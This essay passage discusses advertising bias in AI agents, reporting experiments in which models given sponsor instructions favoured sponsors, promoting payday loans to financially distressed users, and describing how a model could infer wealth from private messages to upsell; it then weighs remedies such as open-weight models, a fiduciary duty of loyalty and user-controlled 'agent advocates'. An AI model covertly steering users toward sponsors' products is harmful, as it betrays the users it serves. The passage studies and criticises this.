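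This defence is easy for someone who reads the answer before buying. It helps less when an agent makes the purchase, and a table doesn't show flights the agent left out. It also wouldn't help with a product that nobody in the user's position should buy. When a user described serious money problems and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

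The percentages depend heavily on the method. An early version of Maier and colleagues' test gave a rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%, because the model judging the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions, and Maier and colleagues reused them. The experiments therefore show how models respond to such instructions, but not whether ChatGPT or any other service uses them.

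People seem to expect this kind of bias. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study in which people used chatbots that put advertisements in their answers, 53 participants named worse answers as a drawback, 39 named biased recommendations and 26 named manipulation. Some asked the chatbot to stop advertising. GPT-4o usually prioritized helping them, while the older GPT-3.5 struggled to.

The model can be biased in this way even if the provider never reads the conversation. Inside a protected server, it can estimate a customer's wealth from private messages and recommend the more expensive flight, and the provider receives the commission without seeing the messages.

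### Letting users choose the model

One remedy is to let users choose which model their agent runs on. A user who distrusts an advertising company could switch to a provider funded by subscriptions, or run an open-weight model. Marlinspike, for example, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read.

In the sponsor experiments, the open-weight models favoured sponsors about as often as many commercial ones did, because the bias came from the instructions. Users therefore also need control over the instructions. They have it if they run the whole agent themselves, but not if a company runs an open-weight model for them. Training could also give a model preferences that users would not notice by reading its instructions.

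In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) consider open-weight models an essential but uncertain foundation. Most of the best ones come from large technology companies, which can change their licences or stop releasing models, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also expected capable agents to be too demanding for personal devices for some time. By 2026 an agent running on a good gaming PC could complete more than half the tasks in one benchmark, but agents running on phones were still far behind.

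### A legal duty of loyalty

Another remedy is to make agents owe their users a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. A fiduciary has to act in the client's interests and avoid conflicts between those interests and their own. A provider under this duty could not let an airline's commission influence its agent's recommendation.

Existing consumer law is weaker than a duty of loyalty would be. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship may already violate American rules against deceptive advertising. But a provider could comply by disclosing the sponsorship and still have its agent recommend a worse flight. A duty of loyalty would cover the recommendation itself, and also any search query that revealed more than the task required.

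A legal duty of loyalty would be difficult to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are far from being able to guarantee an agent's loyalty, because models misunderstand instructions or follow them in harmful ways. A court would have to distinguish a disloyal recommendation from a mistaken one. Private inference could make this harder, because the provider would have no record of the conversation. The user's device could keep a record, but one user's record would rarely reveal a bias that appears only across thousands of customers. Regulators would therefore need to run tests like Wu's.

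An agent's duty of loyalty to its user also needs limits. A lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, and an agent that always obeyed its user would endanger other people. But once the law lists exceptions to the duty, governments can add more, so it would not necessarily protect someone a government wants reported.

### Agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose a broader change, from *platform agents*, which a large company controls and designs to serve its own interests, to *agent advocates*, which act only for the users who control them. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare shops without favouring any, or browse a website on the user's behalf so that the site learns less about the user.

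The three researchers expect platform agents to prevail by default, because large companies already have the users, the data and the money. A personal agent would also be hard to leave after years of learning about its user. They therefore call for several public measures:

- Governments should fund capable open models and affordable computing power.
- Regulators should stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and should let people take their data to another provider.
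- Agents should carry credentials that identify their abilities and who is responsible for them, and could also certify a duty of loyalty.
- Shared technical standards should let agents from different developers communicate.
- Independent clearinghouses should check transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and prompt injection.

The proposal addresses Green's fourth premise by changing who decides what the agent sends out. It also has difficulties, several of which Kapoor and colleagues discuss. Users may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient and the platform has better security staff. A company that starts by building advocates may later find that commissions pay better. Earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed for similar reasons.

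Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents are better placed to succeed, because an agent can use several competing services for its user, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. This depends on the services giving the agent access. Signal's barrier shows that a service may have good reasons to refuse, because a rule that forced every app to admit users' agents could also expose the conversations of people who never agreed to it.

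The clearinghouses could create their own privacy problem. They could see who was dealing with whom, and checking for fraud might require them to see much more. Kapoor and colleagues argue that clearinghouses would not become new platforms because they would perform only one function. But a company that processed billions of agents' transactions would hold very revealing records, even if it never saw any prompts.
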